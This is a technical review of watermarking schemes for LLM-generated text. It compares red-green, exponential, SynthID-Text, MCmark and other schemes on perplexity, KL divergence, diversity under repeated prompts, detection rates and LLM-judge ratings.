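Each of the three rules is best only on its own measure. The red-green rule often makes the model choose a 2% token, because it raises that token's probability to 13% when it is green. The χ² rule raises it only to 5% and makes up the lost signal at positions where the model is undecided. The perplexity rule never raises the probability of a 2% token. It always chooses the 98% token when that token is green, which makes the text slightly more predictable than the model's own. It gets the rest of its signal from undecided positions, where swapping one token for the other leaves perplexity unchanged.

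### The test on Llama 3.1-8B

Gloaguen and colleagues found the same pattern in the curves they measured on Llama 3.1-8B. Red-green performed best for KL divergence, the χ² scheme for χ² distance, and soft-PPL for average perplexity, and each of these schemes was derived from the measure on which it did best. The model answered questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers computed the distortion from the model's own probabilities at every token.

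Two schemes were not the best on their own measures. The exponential watermark, which Gloaguen and colleagues extended to allow some distortion, was not the best for average KL divergence. They explain that it uses Gumbel scores while most of the others use binary or binomial ones, so the schemes were not maximising the same quantity. Its detector also differed from the others, comparing the whole distribution of scores with the expected one, although the theory assumes a detector that adds up the scores. Hard-PPL was not the best on its measure because averaging over a text turns its limit into the one that soft-PPL optimises.

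A claim that one watermark dominates another therefore means little without a stated measure of distortion. Researchers can also choose the measure first and derive the best scheme for it, as Gloaguen and colleagues did with soft-PPL. Its win on perplexity confirms the mathematics, but is weak evidence that readers would prefer its text. A win on a measure it was not designed for would be stronger evidence.

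Gloaguen and colleagues looked for such evidence in two ways. First, they measured the perplexity of the finished answers with a different model, Qwen3-30B. Among settings that left this perplexity unchanged, soft-PPL was the most detectable, followed by the exponential watermark and then SynthID-Text. The curves were similar when Ministral-3-14B wrote the answers, except that SynthID-Text damaged the text badly at high strengths. However, this is still a test of perplexity, and text that is predictable under one model tends to be predictable under others.

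The second check is more independent. They replaced perplexity with the average accuracy on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, and one set of school mathematics problems, GSM8K. Soft-PPL again had the best trade-off. But the detection rates came from the ELI5 answers, so the plot combines the detectability of prose with the quality of code and mathematics. Code has less entropy, and the watermark would probably be harder to detect there. (There is also some doubt about the model, since the text names Llama 3.1-8B and the caption of the plot names Ministral-3-14B.)

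Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory optimises one token at a time and keeps the detector fixed. A scheme optimised over whole texts, or designed together with its detector, might do better than any in the table.

### A better red-green rule for perplexity

Wouters (2024) had already asked in *Optimizing Watermarks for Large Language Models* whether a constant δ is the best way to favour green tokens. He considered every rule that, at each position, multiplies the probabilities of all green tokens by one factor and those of all red tokens by another. The red-green watermark is one such rule, but other rules can make the factors depend on the position differently.

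For any of these rules, the damage to log-perplexity from each unit of probability moved from red to green is

B = (average log-probability of the red tokens) − (average log-probability of the green tokens),

where the model's own probabilities weight both averages. If a 98% token is red and a 2% token is green, B is ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. If the colours are the other way round, B is −3.9, and at an even choice it is zero.

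The best rule forces a green token wherever B is at most some threshold β and does not intervene elsewhere. The proof resembles a packing problem, in that a watermark that needs a certain number of extra green tokens should take them where B is lowest. A constant δ doesn't do this, because it biases every position a little, including those where a green token does the most harm.

When β is below zero, raising it improves both detection and perplexity, because the watermark is only pushing the model towards likelier tokens. Negative values of β are therefore never Pareto-optimal.

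Wouters tested the rule on OPT-1.3B with prompts from 500 news articles, generating 64 continuations of 30 tokens per prompt. The rule beat the constant-δ watermark and two distortion-free schemes. Its results matched a bound he computed from the unwatermarked model alone, which suggests that the simplifications in the derivation introduced little error here. He left out a version of the exponential watermark because its detector was slow, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule or that version is better.

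This result is compatible with the one for KL divergence, because a constant δ is optimal for KL divergence and Wouters's rule is optimal for log-perplexity within its class. Wouters also found measures that reversed his ranking. On 300 summaries and 300 translations from English to Romanian, the constant-δ watermark had the better trade-off when he measured quality by word overlap with a reference text (ROUGE-1). It also did better when he measured how much the log-probability varies from token to token.

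### Calculating the detection rate

Even with the rule settled, a provider has to choose γ and δ. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* replaces trial and error with a formula for the detection rate of the red-green watermark. It first predicts the share of green tokens in watermarked text,

γ′ = e^δ γ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1)),

and then the detection rate for T tokens,

TPR ≈ Φ( (√T(γ′ − γ) − z√(γ(1 − γ))) / √(cγ′(1 − γ′)) ).

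Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, z is the detection threshold, and c corrects for dependence between tokens (c = 1 if they are independent). With 50 tokens, γ = 0.5, δ = 1 and an FPR of 5%, the formula predicts that 73% of tokens will be green and that the detector will detect 97% of watermarked texts. The KL divergence is δγ′ − log(1 + γ(e^δ − 1)), which is 0.11 nats per token in this example.

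For a given KL budget, each γ allows only one δ, so the provider only needs to search for the γ with the highest predicted TPR. The researchers recommend starting just below T/(T + z²) and moving down. With 50 tokens and an FPR of 5%, the starting point is 0.95, meaning 95% of the vocabulary is green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues typically used 0.5 or less, and Wouters found that values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best for his rule.

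Large green lists look good in theory because they rarely block the token the model would have chosen. If γ is 0.9 and the watermark bans red tokens entirely, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.105 nats per token, slightly less than in the example above. The detector would still catch every watermarked text, because each would be entirely green, while ordinary text of 50 tokens would contain five red ones on average.

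This calculation assumes that green tokens have about 90% of the probability at every position. If a single token has 98% of the probability, it is red one time in ten, and banning it then produces a KL divergence of 3.9 nats. The average divergence at such positions is about 0.4 nats, nearly four times the predicted figure.

The prediction of γ′ depends on the same assumption, that the model's probabilities are spread so evenly over the vocabulary that a random green list almost always holds about a fraction γ of the total probability. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the predicted count is 176 green tokens out of 200, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured 159.5 on OPT-1.3B. At δ = 1 and a threshold of z = 4, the predicted TPR is 99.8% if c is 1, but they measured 76.7%.

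The researchers report a very close fit between predicted and measured green shares, with an R² of at least 0.98 for three small models. But they fitted a line through the origin and allowed it any slope, so predictions that were always 10% too high would also have fitted perfectly.

In their main experiments, they compared their settings with a grid search over γ and δ, Wouters's rule and the method from *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*. They used GPT-2, OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, which are all small and several years old, and ran a further test on Gemma-2 9B. Their settings consistently gave the best trade-off between TPR and KL divergence. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* had itself claimed Pareto optimality on the same two measures in 2024, which shows how much such claims depend on the alternatives considered.

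The new method beat the grid search for a similar reason. Both methods choose settings for the same watermark, so a complete search would have done at least as well. The grid only covered γ from 0.1 to 0.9, while the new method started at 0.95. The formula found a region that the grid had missed, but a slightly larger grid would have found it too.

The tests used 50 tokens and a nominal FPR of 5%, with a threshold taken from the normal distribution. This approximation is poor at γ = 0.95. With γ just below the starting point, an unwatermarked text of 50 tokens has about a 7% chance of containing no red tokens, and the detector would flag it. The comparison may therefore make the new settings look a little better than they are, and a provider who needs an FPR of 0.1% or less can't rely on it.

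### Assumptions that fail in practice

Wouters's rule yields the most extra green tokens for a given loss of perplexity. His argument that it also gives the highest detection rate assumes that green tokens occur independently of one another in watermarked text, but he found that they don't. Some texts leave the model more freedom than others, so a text with many green tokens so far is likely to get more. The counts therefore vary more than a binomial distribution predicts, and the discrepancy grows with the strength of the watermark until nearly every token is green. The formula in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* assumes only that the dependence between tokens fades quickly with distance, and it uses c to correct for the excess variation. The values of c were largest for Wikipedia text, which keeps to one topic and style for long stretches.

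The dependence matters more for the predicted TPR than for the choice of settings. If c is the same for all settings, it changes the predicted TPR but not which setting has the highest one. However, the researchers found that c differs between models and datasets. It may also change with the strength of the watermark, which could change the ranking of settings.

A second assumption is that unwatermarked text contains a share γ of green tokens. Wouters measured this on 10,000 unwatermarked continuations of 30 tokens with γ = 0.25, and the model gave green tokens an average probability of 0.2574 because the key happened to colour some common word pairs green. This raises the expected z-score by only 0.24 over 200 tokens but by 1.7 over 10,000 tokens, so a detector using the theoretical threshold would flag too many long documents.

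The derivations also treat each position separately. Wouters assumes that changing earlier tokens doesn't, on average, change the opportunities at later ones. He points out that a cleverer scheme could accept a red token now if it led to several green ones later.

### The limit for whole texts

In *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) drop the restriction to single tokens and let the designer choose the watermark and detector together. They look for the smallest share of watermarked texts that such a pair can miss while keeping the FPR at or below α for every unwatermarked text.

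The answer follows from a short argument. A human might write any given text x, so the detector may flag x under at most a share α of the possible keys. If the watermarked model writes x with probability P(x), at most α of that probability can fall on keys under which the detector flags it. The rest goes undetected. Adding this up over all texts gives

missed share ≥ Σ max(P(x) − α, 0).

Suppose a model gives the same answer to a question 60% of the time, and each of its other answers is rare. At an FPR of 1%, any distortion-free watermark must miss at least 59% of the model's answers. Distortion lowers this bound only by making the common answer less common. If the watermark may move 10% of the total probability to other answers, the bound falls to 49%.

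For ordinary prose, by contrast, the bound is practically zero because any particular 200-token text is extremely improbable. Seventeen choices between two equally likely tokens would be enough for an FPR of one in 100,000, because a watermark could take the green token every time, and unmarked text would match all 17 with a probability of about one in 131,000.

The bound also shows how far a fixed detector can fall short of the best possible detection rate. In the hypothetical program of 200 tokens, where every position offers one token at 98% and another at 2%, the red-green watermark with δ = 2 had an expected z of 1.8. At an FPR of one in 100,000, it would catch fewer than 1% of such programs. A distortion-free scheme, which leaves the average probability of every program unchanged, must miss at least about 9% of them, so in principle it could catch up to 91%.

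He et al. prove that schemes reaching this bound exist, but their constructions work on whole texts, and a language model generates one token at a time. A practical version has to apply the idea to each token and add up the evidence, which may lose some of the advantage. Some constructions also need a detector with access to the model's probabilities, while others avoid this by adapting the shared random numbers to the model.

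*Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (2024) follows the second approach. Its watermark adapts to the model's distribution, and its detector is designed to match. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the watermark as powerful but not robust.

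## What does perplexity measure, and what does it miss?

Wouters, and Gloaguen and colleagues, each derived watermarks that are optimal for perplexity, and many other researchers use it as their main measure of text quality. It takes little computation and needs no human readers. But it measures only how predictable a text is, so dull or repetitive text can score well, and so can a model that gives a hundred users the same answer.

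### Computing perplexity

To compute perplexity, a researcher feeds a finished text to a language model, called the scoring model, and records the probability p it gives to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p ).

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15, so the perplexity is e^1.15, or 3.16. The text was about as hard to predict as if each token had been chosen from three equally likely options. If the last token had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10, so one improbable token can dominate the result for a short text.

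Perplexity depends on the scoring model. If a different model gave the last token a probability of 0.4, the perplexity would be 2.24. Wouters scored each text with the model that wrote it. Gloaguen and colleagues scored Llama's answers with the larger Qwen3-30B, and Park and colleagues scored texts in six languages with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their figures aren't comparable because the scoring models were trained on different data and may also split the same text into different tokens.

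Temperature changes perplexity even without a watermark. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%. Text sampled at temperature 1 has a perplexity of 1.65 at such positions. At temperature 0.7, the model picks the likelier token 88% of the time, and perplexity falls to 1.48 if the scoring model uses temperature 1, or 1.45 if it also uses 0.7. Gloaguen and colleagues generated text at 0.7 and scored it at 1.0, which is fine as long as every scheme is tested with the same two settings.

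Researchers also have to combine the perplexities of many texts into one number. Suppose ten unwatermarked texts each have a perplexity of 8, and the watermark changes only one of them. It might turn that text into gibberish with a perplexity of 80, or into a repetitive loop with a perplexity of 1.2.

| What happens to the one text | Mean | Median | Exponential of the mean logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
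| Nothing | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| It becomes gibberish | 15.2 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| It becomes a loop | 7.3 | 8.0 | 6.6 |

The median misses both gibberish and loops. Gibberish raises the mean sharply. Loops lower the mean, and affect the average logarithm more, so they look like an improvement on both measures. Park and colleagues use the median, while Wouters and Gloaguen and colleagues report log-perplexity. Logarithms also make comparisons across different kinds of text fairer, because they measure proportional changes. An average of raw differences counts a rise from 5 to 6 the same as a rise from 50 to 51, although the first is 20% and the second is 2%.

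The definition of perplexity also varies between papers. Gloaguen and colleagues describe a text's perplexity as the average of its tokens' individual perplexities. In the four-token example, these are 2, 4, 1.25 and 10, so the text's perplexity would be 4.3 instead of 3.16.

### Why lower is not better

Perplexity works reasonably well as a quality measure when a watermark harms a text by forcing unlikely words into it, as a strong red-green bias does. This helps explain why perplexity agreed well with established quality measures in *WaterJudge*. However, lower perplexity rarely means that a text is better, even though higher perplexity often means that it is worse.

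Repetition is the clearest example of a flaw that perplexity misses. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model gives a high probability to its appearing again, so each further repetition lowers the text's perplexity. Piet and colleagues rejected perplexity for *MARKMYWORDS* for this reason. They instead used ratings from another language model and checked them with MAUVE, which measures how far the watermarked texts as a group differ from the unwatermarked ones. MAUVE works best with more than 5,000 texts, but their benchmark generated only 296 for each setting. The MAUVE scores had a standard deviation of 1.3%, so they treated any score within 2.5% of the unwatermarked baseline as near-optimal.

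A watermark can also lower perplexity without causing loops. In Wouters's rule, settings with β below zero improve both detection and perplexity. In the earlier example, two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the key always makes one green and the other red, setting β = −1 forces the likelier token whenever it is green and otherwise leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The share of green tokens rises from 50% to 60%, enough to detect the watermark in about 400 tokens, and perplexity falls from 1.65 to 1.44.

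The watermark lowers perplexity without improving the text, by making the model greedier, meaning more inclined to choose the likeliest token. The token with a 20% probability now appears 10% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 has nearly the same effect, reducing that token's share to 12% and the perplexity to 1.48. Providers could already lower the temperature if they wanted more predictable text, but most don't lower it to zero because users value some variety.

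A fair test of such a watermark would compare it with an unwatermarked model at a lower temperature, set so that both have the same perplexity. If readers liked the two equally, the watermark would have done no harm to quality beyond that of greedier sampling. A comparison with the original model at its usual temperature wrongly credits the watermark with the effect of greedier sampling.

### Signed and absolute change

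Researchers usually report how much the watermark changes perplexity. A signed change of +1 means the text became less predictable, and −1 means it became more predictable. The absolute change is 1 in both cases.

The choice between signed and absolute changes in perplexity depends on the claim being tested. If a designer claims that a watermark leaves the model's output unchanged, a fall in perplexity counts against the claim as much as a rise does, so the absolute change is more useful. Absolute changes also don't cancel when averaged. If perplexity rises by 1 in six languages and falls by 1 in six others, the average signed change is zero, while the average absolute change is 1. But for a claim about quality, the direction matters, because a rise can indicate odd words and a fall can indicate repetition, and these faults have different remedies.

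Random noise also makes absolute changes larger than zero. Suppose the perplexity of individual texts has a standard deviation of 5, and researchers compare two sets of 500 independent texts from the same unwatermarked model. The difference between the two means has a standard deviation of 5 × √(2/500), or 0.32. Its average is zero, but its average absolute value is 0.8 times that standard deviation, or 0.25. Repeating the comparison in more languages brings the average signed change closer to zero but leaves the average absolute change at 0.25. Reducing the average absolute change requires more texts per language, and halving it requires four times as many.

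Park and colleagues' comparison averages the absolute values of changes in median perplexity, giving 1.310 for the exponential watermark and 0.463 for SynthID-Text. Averaging absolute values keeps random increases and decreases from cancelling, which matters most for distortion-free schemes like these, whose expected change is zero by design. Noise probably explains only a small part of these figures, since Park and colleagues' own scheme stayed between 0.10 and 0.14 with the same number of texts, even when they fixed one of its settings for all languages.

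The rest can be real without contradicting the guarantee. As Park and colleagues note about their own theorem, the guarantee doesn't cover the distribution under a fixed key or whole sequences of tokens. One key's bias toward certain tokens could therefore shift perplexity, and so could repeated contexts. The overlap in wording between different outputs also changed much more with the exponential watermark (by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with SynthID-Text (0.004). These are absolute values too, so they don't show whether the outputs became more or less alike.

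Comparing a second unwatermarked run with the first in the same way would show how much of the gap is noise. Repeating the test with many keys would show whether the signed changes average to zero, as the guarantee implies.

### One key, one answer

Perplexity would not measure a watermark's effect on diversity even if it were computed perfectly, because researchers compute it for one text at a time. A hundred different answers and a hundred copies of one typical answer can have the same average perplexity.

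The exponential watermark can return the same answer every time a user repeats a prompt. The last few tokens before the answer are the same each time, so with the same key, the hash gives every candidate token the same random number r. The model's probabilities p are also the same, so the same token has the largest r^(1/p) and is chosen again. That token becomes part of the context for the next one, so every later token is the same too.

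This is all consistent with the distortion-free property. If a model would answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, the watermark makes it always answer "yes" under 80% of keys and always "no" under the other 20%. The average over keys is right, but a user with a single key only ever sees one answer. The inverse-transform and binary schemes that Piet and colleagues tested are also deterministic once the key is fixed. Of their four schemes, only the red-green watermark still draws tokens at random.

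The tournament watermark lies between these extremes. Consider a position where two tokens have a probability of 50% each. Without a watermark, two answers to the same prompt will differ there half the time. With a red-green watermark at δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, they differ about 35% of the time, averaged over keys. With a 30-layer tournament and two competitors per match, the formula given earlier implies that they differ at most 10% of the time, because each layer removes some of the remaining randomness. With the exponential watermark, they never differ there.

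The loss of variety affects users who ask for another version, developers who generate many answers to pick the best one, and a teacher whose students all type in the same essay question. It can also break other methods of generating text. Wouters found that the inverse-transform watermark did very poorly on summaries and translations because its fixed choices don't work with beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and keeps the best.

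Wouters also measured diversity directly, as the share of distinct two- and three-token sequences in all the model's output. Diversity fell for the red-green watermark and fell more for his own rule, which had the best perplexity. It also fell for DiPmark, a distortion-free scheme. But at very high strengths, the diversity of the red-green texts rose again, possibly because the watermark was forcing the model to use a wide range of unlikely tokens. So more diversity isn't always good either, and Wouters cites evidence that such counts match human judgments of diversity poorly.

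### Diversity at equal detection

Gloaguen and colleagues tested what happens when users repeat a prompt. They had Llama 3.1-8B answer each of 100 ELI5 questions 100 times under each watermark, for a total of 10,000 answers per watermark. They used a temperature of 0.7 and a length of 200 tokens.

They measured diversity with self-BLEU, which compares each answer to a question with the other answers to it and scores how many sequences of up to three tokens they share. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means low diversity. They averaged the scores over all questions, since some questions have only one sensible answer.

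A weak watermark would reduce diversity less simply because it is weak, so the comparison uses settings that gave every scheme the same detection rate, a true positive rate of 95% at a false positive rate of 1%. This rate and the log-perplexity come from the separate set of 1,000 answers used for the trade-off curves.

The two schemes with the best perplexity, soft-PPL (a new scheme, which ranked first) and the exponential watermark, had the lowest diversity. Both limit distortion only on average over keys. Schemes that limit it under every key, such as the red-green watermark, kept more diversity but had worse perplexity.

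The theory predicts this, because these two schemes rely on other keys to balance each choice, and a provider with one key never uses the others. Soft-PPL does achieve better perplexity, but the usual plots leave out part of what it gives up.

The negative correlation between quality and diversity depends on few points, because the plot contains only one model and a handful of schemes. Quality here means perplexity, which itself favours less varied text, though soft-PPL also did well on programming and mathematics. Self-BLEU measures shared wording, so it can't distinguish a hundred different arguments in similar phrases from a hundred paraphrases of one argument. This hardly matters for the exponential watermark, because its identical texts share both wording and content.

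### Drift under repeated prompts

*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proves that no detectable watermark can preserve a model's distribution when users repeat a prompt and the provider keeps the same key. "Unbiased" in the title means the same as "distortion-free" in this report.

If a detector can distinguish watermarked from unwatermarked text, then under at least some keys the distribution of answers must differ from the model's own. The difference may be tiny for one answer, but it accumulates over many. Wu and colleagues measure the overlap of the two distributions with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. For m independent answers, the coefficient is the single-answer value raised to the power m, so an overlap of 0.99 falls to 0.37 after 100 answers and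 to 0.00004 after 1,000.

The theorem shows that the drift exists but not that anyone would notice it. The best test for it might need the secret key or an impractical amount of computation. Experiments are needed to measure how large the drift is in practice.

Earlier tests of distortion-free schemes mostly compared averages over many prompts. *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, supports the MCmark scheme's guarantee by showing that perplexity in summaries and BLEU in translations stay close to the original model's. Such averages can hide large changes on individual prompts if some scores rise and others fall.

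Wu and colleagues ran both kinds of test. In the usual one, a model answered 1,000 prompts once each. In the other, it answered ten prompts 1,000 times each with a fixed key. For each of these ten, they took the absolute difference between average perplexity with and without the watermark, then averaged the ten differences. They made the same comparison between two runs of the unwatermarked model, which gives the noise level missing from many other studies. The table gives their results for summaries, along with detection rates from a separate test on longer, open-ended texts.

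| Scheme | Perplexity, 1,000 prompts once each | Average absolute gap, 10 prompts repeated | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 6.39 | 0.18 | – |
| Red-green, δ = 0.5 | 6.52 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Red-green, δ = 2 | 8.37 | 1.94 | 97% |
| MCmark, n = 10 | 6.39 | 0.25 | 97% |
| SynthID-Text | 6.37 | 0.83 | 97% |
| EXP-Edit | 6.19 | 2.00 | 72% |

EXP-Edit, Kuditipudi and colleagues' version of the exponential watermark, takes its random numbers from a fixed list. In the usual test, its text scores slightly better than unwatermarked text. But with repeated prompts, the gap between the two is as large as it is for a red-green watermark at δ = 2.

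However, the two gaps have different causes. The red-green watermark raised average perplexity by 1.98 in the first test, close to its gap of 1.94 in the second, which suggests that it made nearly every prompt's answers less predictable. EXP-Edit lowered the average by only 0.20, so its gap of 2.00 must come mostly from rises on some prompts and falls on others. Lost diversity would produce this pattern, because if a model gives only a few different answers to a prompt, their average perplexity depends on which answers the key selects. An absolute gap of 2 can therefore mean worse text in one scheme and less varied text in another.

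Small gaps in perplexity are hard to interpret because unwatermarked runs also differ from each other. The red-green watermark with δ = 0.5 is not distortion-free, yet its gap is smaller than the one between two unwatermarked runs. With only ten prompts, another pair of unwatermarked runs could easily have given 0.10 or 0.27, so MCmark's 0.25 isn't clear evidence of drift in perplexity. The translation results are less favourable. MCmark's average gap in BLEU was 1.58 points, compared with 0.12 for two unwatermarked runs, 2.00 for red-green at δ = 2 and 2.53 for SynthID-Text.

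Wu and colleagues also derive a limit on how large a gap chance could produce. For ROUGE-1, which lies between 0 and 1, the limit for 10,000 answers and a 5% false alarm rate is 0.03 above the noise level. EXP-Edit exceeds the noise level by 0.040, and ITS-Edit, a similar scheme based on inverse-transform sampling, exceeds it by 0.052. SynthID-Text's excess of 0.021 is below the limit. The limit is very cautious because it holds for any distribution of scores, so smaller gaps may still be real. It accounts for chance in the answers but not in the choice of prompts or key, and another key might shift the scores for each prompt differently.

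The benchmark's overall score partly hides the results of the new repeated-prompt test. It combines the relative changes from both tests into one score out of 100, with 60% of the weight on the usual test, where distortion-free schemes do well by design. Applied to the published figures, the formula gives EXP-Edit about 94 and red-green at δ = 2 about 88. On the repeated-prompt test alone, red-green scores higher, with 89 to EXP-Edit's 86.

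MCmark does best in the comparison, matching SynthID-Text's detection rate with less drift. Three of the benchmark's four authors also designed MCmark, so an independent replication would be useful. The comparison also includes only one configuration of SynthID-Text, and using fewer layers would presumably lower both its drift and its detection rate.

### Restoring variety

The simplest remedy for the deterministic schemes is to skip the watermark at randomly chosen positions and draw those tokens from the model as usual. Piet and colleagues recommend skipping 5% of tokens. If the model draws a different token at a skipped position, the context changes and the rest of the answer can differ. The first skip comes after about 20 tokens on average, so two answers may still open with the same sentence.

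If the software skips a share s of the tokens, the average signal per token is multiplied by 1 − s, and the required length grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − s)². Skipping 5% of tokens makes the required text 11% longer, skipping 20% makes it 56% longer, and skipping 50% makes it four times as long. In tests by Piet and colleagues, higher skip rates were associated with larger watermarks and higher quality ratings, and had no clear effect on resistance to tampering. A 5% skip rate seems a good tradeoff for a provider who wants an exponential watermark, though nobody in these studies measured how much diversity it restores among responses to the same prompt.

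Schemes that use a fixed list of random numbers can start each answer at a random place in the list. The number of possible answers to a prompt is then at most the length of the list. Piet and colleagues found that longer lists made the watermark harder to detect and easier to remove, and recommended a length of four, which would allow only four different answers to each prompt.

Another option is to leave the start of each answer unwatermarked until the model has made enough random choices. This gives a strong guarantee that nobody without the key can tell watermarked text from unwatermarked text. It also creates a loophole, described by Piet and colleagues, in which a user adds the first few unmarked tokens to the prompt, asks the model to continue, and repeats this until the whole text is free of the watermark. Short answers also lose much of their watermark signal.

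GumbelSoft, a variant of the exponential watermark, adds the keyed random numbers to the logits and then samples a token from the result instead of always taking the one with the highest score. This restores some randomness under a fixed key, but the scheme no longer has an exact guarantee for single tokens. In Park and colleagues' tests, GumbelSoft changed the overlap between outputs by 0.058, compared with 0.071 for the exponential watermark, and its AUROC was slightly higher (0.990 against 0.988). Those tests used one answer per prompt, so they show only part of the benefit.

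SynthID-Text switches the watermark off when a context recurs within an answer, but this doesn't solve the problem because it doesn't track contexts across answers. A second answer to the same prompt can therefore reuse the same contexts and scores as the first. The provider would have to remember contexts across answers or rotate between several keys. With ten keys, the detector has to run ten tests on every text, each with an FPR of about 0.1% to keep the overall FPR at 1%. This stricter threshold again requires longer texts or lowers the detection rate.

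## Do human readers, model judges and task scores show the same loss?

Perplexity only measures how predictable a text is, so researchers also ask people or other language models, which are cheaper, whether watermarked text is worse. Researchers can also give the watermarked model problems with known answers and count how many it solves. The results sometimes conflict, partly because some of these tests could detect only a large loss in quality.

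### A language model as judge

In *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking*, Singh and Zou (2023) had Llama-2-7B continue excerpts of up to 50 words from Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts. The model continued each excerpt once without a watermark and once with a red-green watermark (γ = 0.25, δ = 4). GPT-3.5-Turbo rated both continuations from 1 to 5 for relevance, depth of detail, clarity, coherence, originality, use of specific examples and accuracy. It then chose the better one or declared a tie.

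The judge preferred the unwatermarked text in 67.4% of the 1,003 pairs and the watermarked text in 25.5%. The watermarked texts lost most clearly on coherence, depth and use of examples. In more than half of the pairs, both texts got the same score for accuracy. Singh and Zou take this as a sign that the watermark does not affect accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the judge may not have checked any facts. In the example they print, it gave both texts full marks for accuracy on the grounds that neither contained anything that needed checking.

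A δ of 4 is also a strong setting. When Singh and Zou compared δ values of 2, 4 and 8, the judge's preference for unwatermarked text grew with δ, and the gap in scores widened on all seven criteria, most of all on depth. At δ = 2, the preference was much weaker, but the key holder could still detect the watermark.

They also tried other judges on 200 of the news pairs. GPT-4 preferred the unwatermarked text in 75% of them. With a simpler prompt that listed no criteria, GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same totals as with the original prompt, but the two prompts led to the same verdict in only 76.5% of pairs. Two judges giving random verdicts in GPT-3.5's overall proportions would agree on 52%. A small judge, Llama-2-7B-chat, agreed with the GPT judges about half the time, which is close to chance.

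The printed example, an advertisement for land in North Carolina, shows that a single verdict can change with the prompt. With the detailed prompt, GPT-3.5 preferred the unwatermarked continuation. With the simple prompt, it chose the watermarked one, citing its suggestions of a homestead or a place to park an RV. (The caption swaps the two labels, apparently by mistake.) Averages over a thousand pairs are much more reliable than any single verdict.

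### A classifier without the key

Singh and Zou also trained a small neural network to tell watermarked text from unwatermarked text without the secret key. An OpenAI model first turned each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content and style. The network labelled 71% of texts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Logistic regression, a simpler method, reached about 56%. Both the network's accuracy and the judge's preference rose with δ.

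A classifier like this can reveal that a provider uses a watermark, but it doesn't measure quality, because it learns any consistent difference between the two sets of texts, even a harmless one. For example, if the key happened to make the model write "large" more often than "big", the classifier could use that difference even though no reader would mind it.

Singh and Zou tested EXP-Edit, a distortion-free scheme designed by Kuditipudi and colleagues. The classifier recognised its texts more easily than those of the red-green watermark, with an accuracy above 80% and an AUROC of 0.926. Singh and Zou conclude that the scheme noticeably affects quality. But Wu and colleagues later proved that any detectable watermark must change the distribution of texts if the provider keeps the same key. A classifier trained on texts from one key can detect that change even if every text is as good as it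 would be without the watermark.

### Position and length bias

When a language model compares two texts, it may favour the one it reads first, or the one it reads second, whatever their quality. This is called position bias. Suppose a judge has a real preference in 60% of pairs and simply picks the first text in the other 40%. Where it has a real preference, it chooses the unwatermarked text four times out of five. Its results then depend on the order in which it sees the texts:

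| Procedure | Unwatermarked wins | Watermarked wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatermarked text always first | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Random order | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| Both orders, and a win only if the verdicts agree | 48% | 12% | 40% |

Singh and Zou used random order, which removes the unfair advantage of position. The difference between wins and losses is 36 points, the same as when the judge sees both orders. But judging each pair in both orders also shows which verdicts depended on position, because they turn into ties.

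Judges may also favour longer texts (verbosity bias), and swapping the order doesn't correct for this. A watermark can change the length of a text, as it did in *WaterJudge* when the end token was on the red list. Two of the criteria that Singh and Zou used, depth of detail and use of specific examples, practically reward length. Their simple prompt, which included an instruction to ignore length, produced almost the same totals. If the judge followed that instruction, this suggests that length wasn't the main cause. Comparing texts of equal length is safer.

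Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, took both precautions. Llama-3.2-3B continued web texts by about 200 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini compared each watermarked continuation with an unwatermarked one in both orders. They report the net preference score, which is

(pairs won by watermarked text − pairs won by unwatermarked text) / all pairs, including ties.

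A score of 0 means no overall preference, and negative scores favour the unwatermarked text. The same formula gives −0.42 for Singh and Zou's result.

Schäfer and colleagues propose DEW, a watermark that biases each token according to its meaning and the meaning of the text before it, so that some of the signal survives rewording. The parameter λ sets the watermark's strength. The researchers compared DEW with ten other schemes and measured perplexity with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B.

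| Scheme | TPR at 1% FPR | Median perplexity | Net preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 6.68 | −0.002 |
| k-SemStamp | 81.9% | 8.00 | +0.088 |
| DEW, λ = 2.0 | 98.6% | 8.94 | −0.046 |
| DiPmark | 99.7% | 9.15 | −0.047 |
| SIR | 97.4% | 9.79 | −0.261 |
| DEW, λ = 2.5 | 99.9% | 9.85 | −0.108 |
| Red-green, δ = 2 | 99.9% | 10.46 | −0.113 |
| ATW | 100% | 11.10 | −0.048 |

In Schäfer and colleagues' tests, perplexity often doesn't match the judge's ratings. SIR and the stronger version of DEW have nearly the same perplexity, but the judge rated SIR far lower. ATW has the worst perplexity, yet its net preference score is about the same as DiPmark's. Across all twelve configurations, the Spearman correlation between the two measures is 0.66. *WaterJudge* had earlier reported much higher correlations, above 0.9, between perplexity and established quality measures.

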